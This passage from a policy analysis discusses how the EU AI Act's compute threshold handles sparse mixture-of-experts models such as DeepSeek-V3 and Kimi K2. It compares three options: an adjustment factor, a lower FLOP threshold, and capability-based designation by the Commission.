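Any factor above about 2.6 puts DeepSeek-V3 over the EU threshold, and the published evidence falls on both sides of that figure. The last row extrapolates the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. Regulators would also have to choose the dense design, text and training recipe for the comparison. These choices can change the factor substantially, as a single study found a factor of 8 to 16 on familiar text and 2 to 4 on other text. A developer who wanted a low factor could pick an unusually good dense baseline. The measure is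 useful for research, but using it for regulation would replace a count that outsiders can check to within a few per cent with one that could be off by a factor of several.

The Commission could instead lower the threshold, which Article 51 of the AI Act lets it amend by delegated act when algorithms improve. A threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would cover DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and, narrowly, Kimi K2, but still not A.X K2. It would also cover a dense model with 34 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which on the evidence above should be clearly weaker than a sparse model trained with the same compute. Any single threshold low enough to cover capable sparse models early will also cover less capable dense ones. This may matter less as developers of large models move to MoE designs, but the Commission would have to keep revising the threshold because data and training methods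 improve as well.

The last option needs no new law, because Article 51 already lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII also include test results and the number of business users. This route is based on capability, so it works equally well whether the gains came from sparsity, data or something else.

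Its weakness is timing. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but officials can test capabilities only once a model exists, and by then an open model's weights may already be public. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer can dispute them more easily than a compute calculation. Designation takes staff and time for each model, and the compute-based definitions of frontier models in California and New York provide no equivalent to designation.

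Designation still seems the best answer to the capability problem in the EU, because relatively few models need such a review. The Commission could use compute to choose which models to test, for instance any model above 10^24 FLOP whose developer reports many more total than active parameters. All four MoE models with token counts in the table above would qualify. An active-parameter estimate is accurate enough for this purpose, and if developers reported both counts, officials could tell which models to test first.
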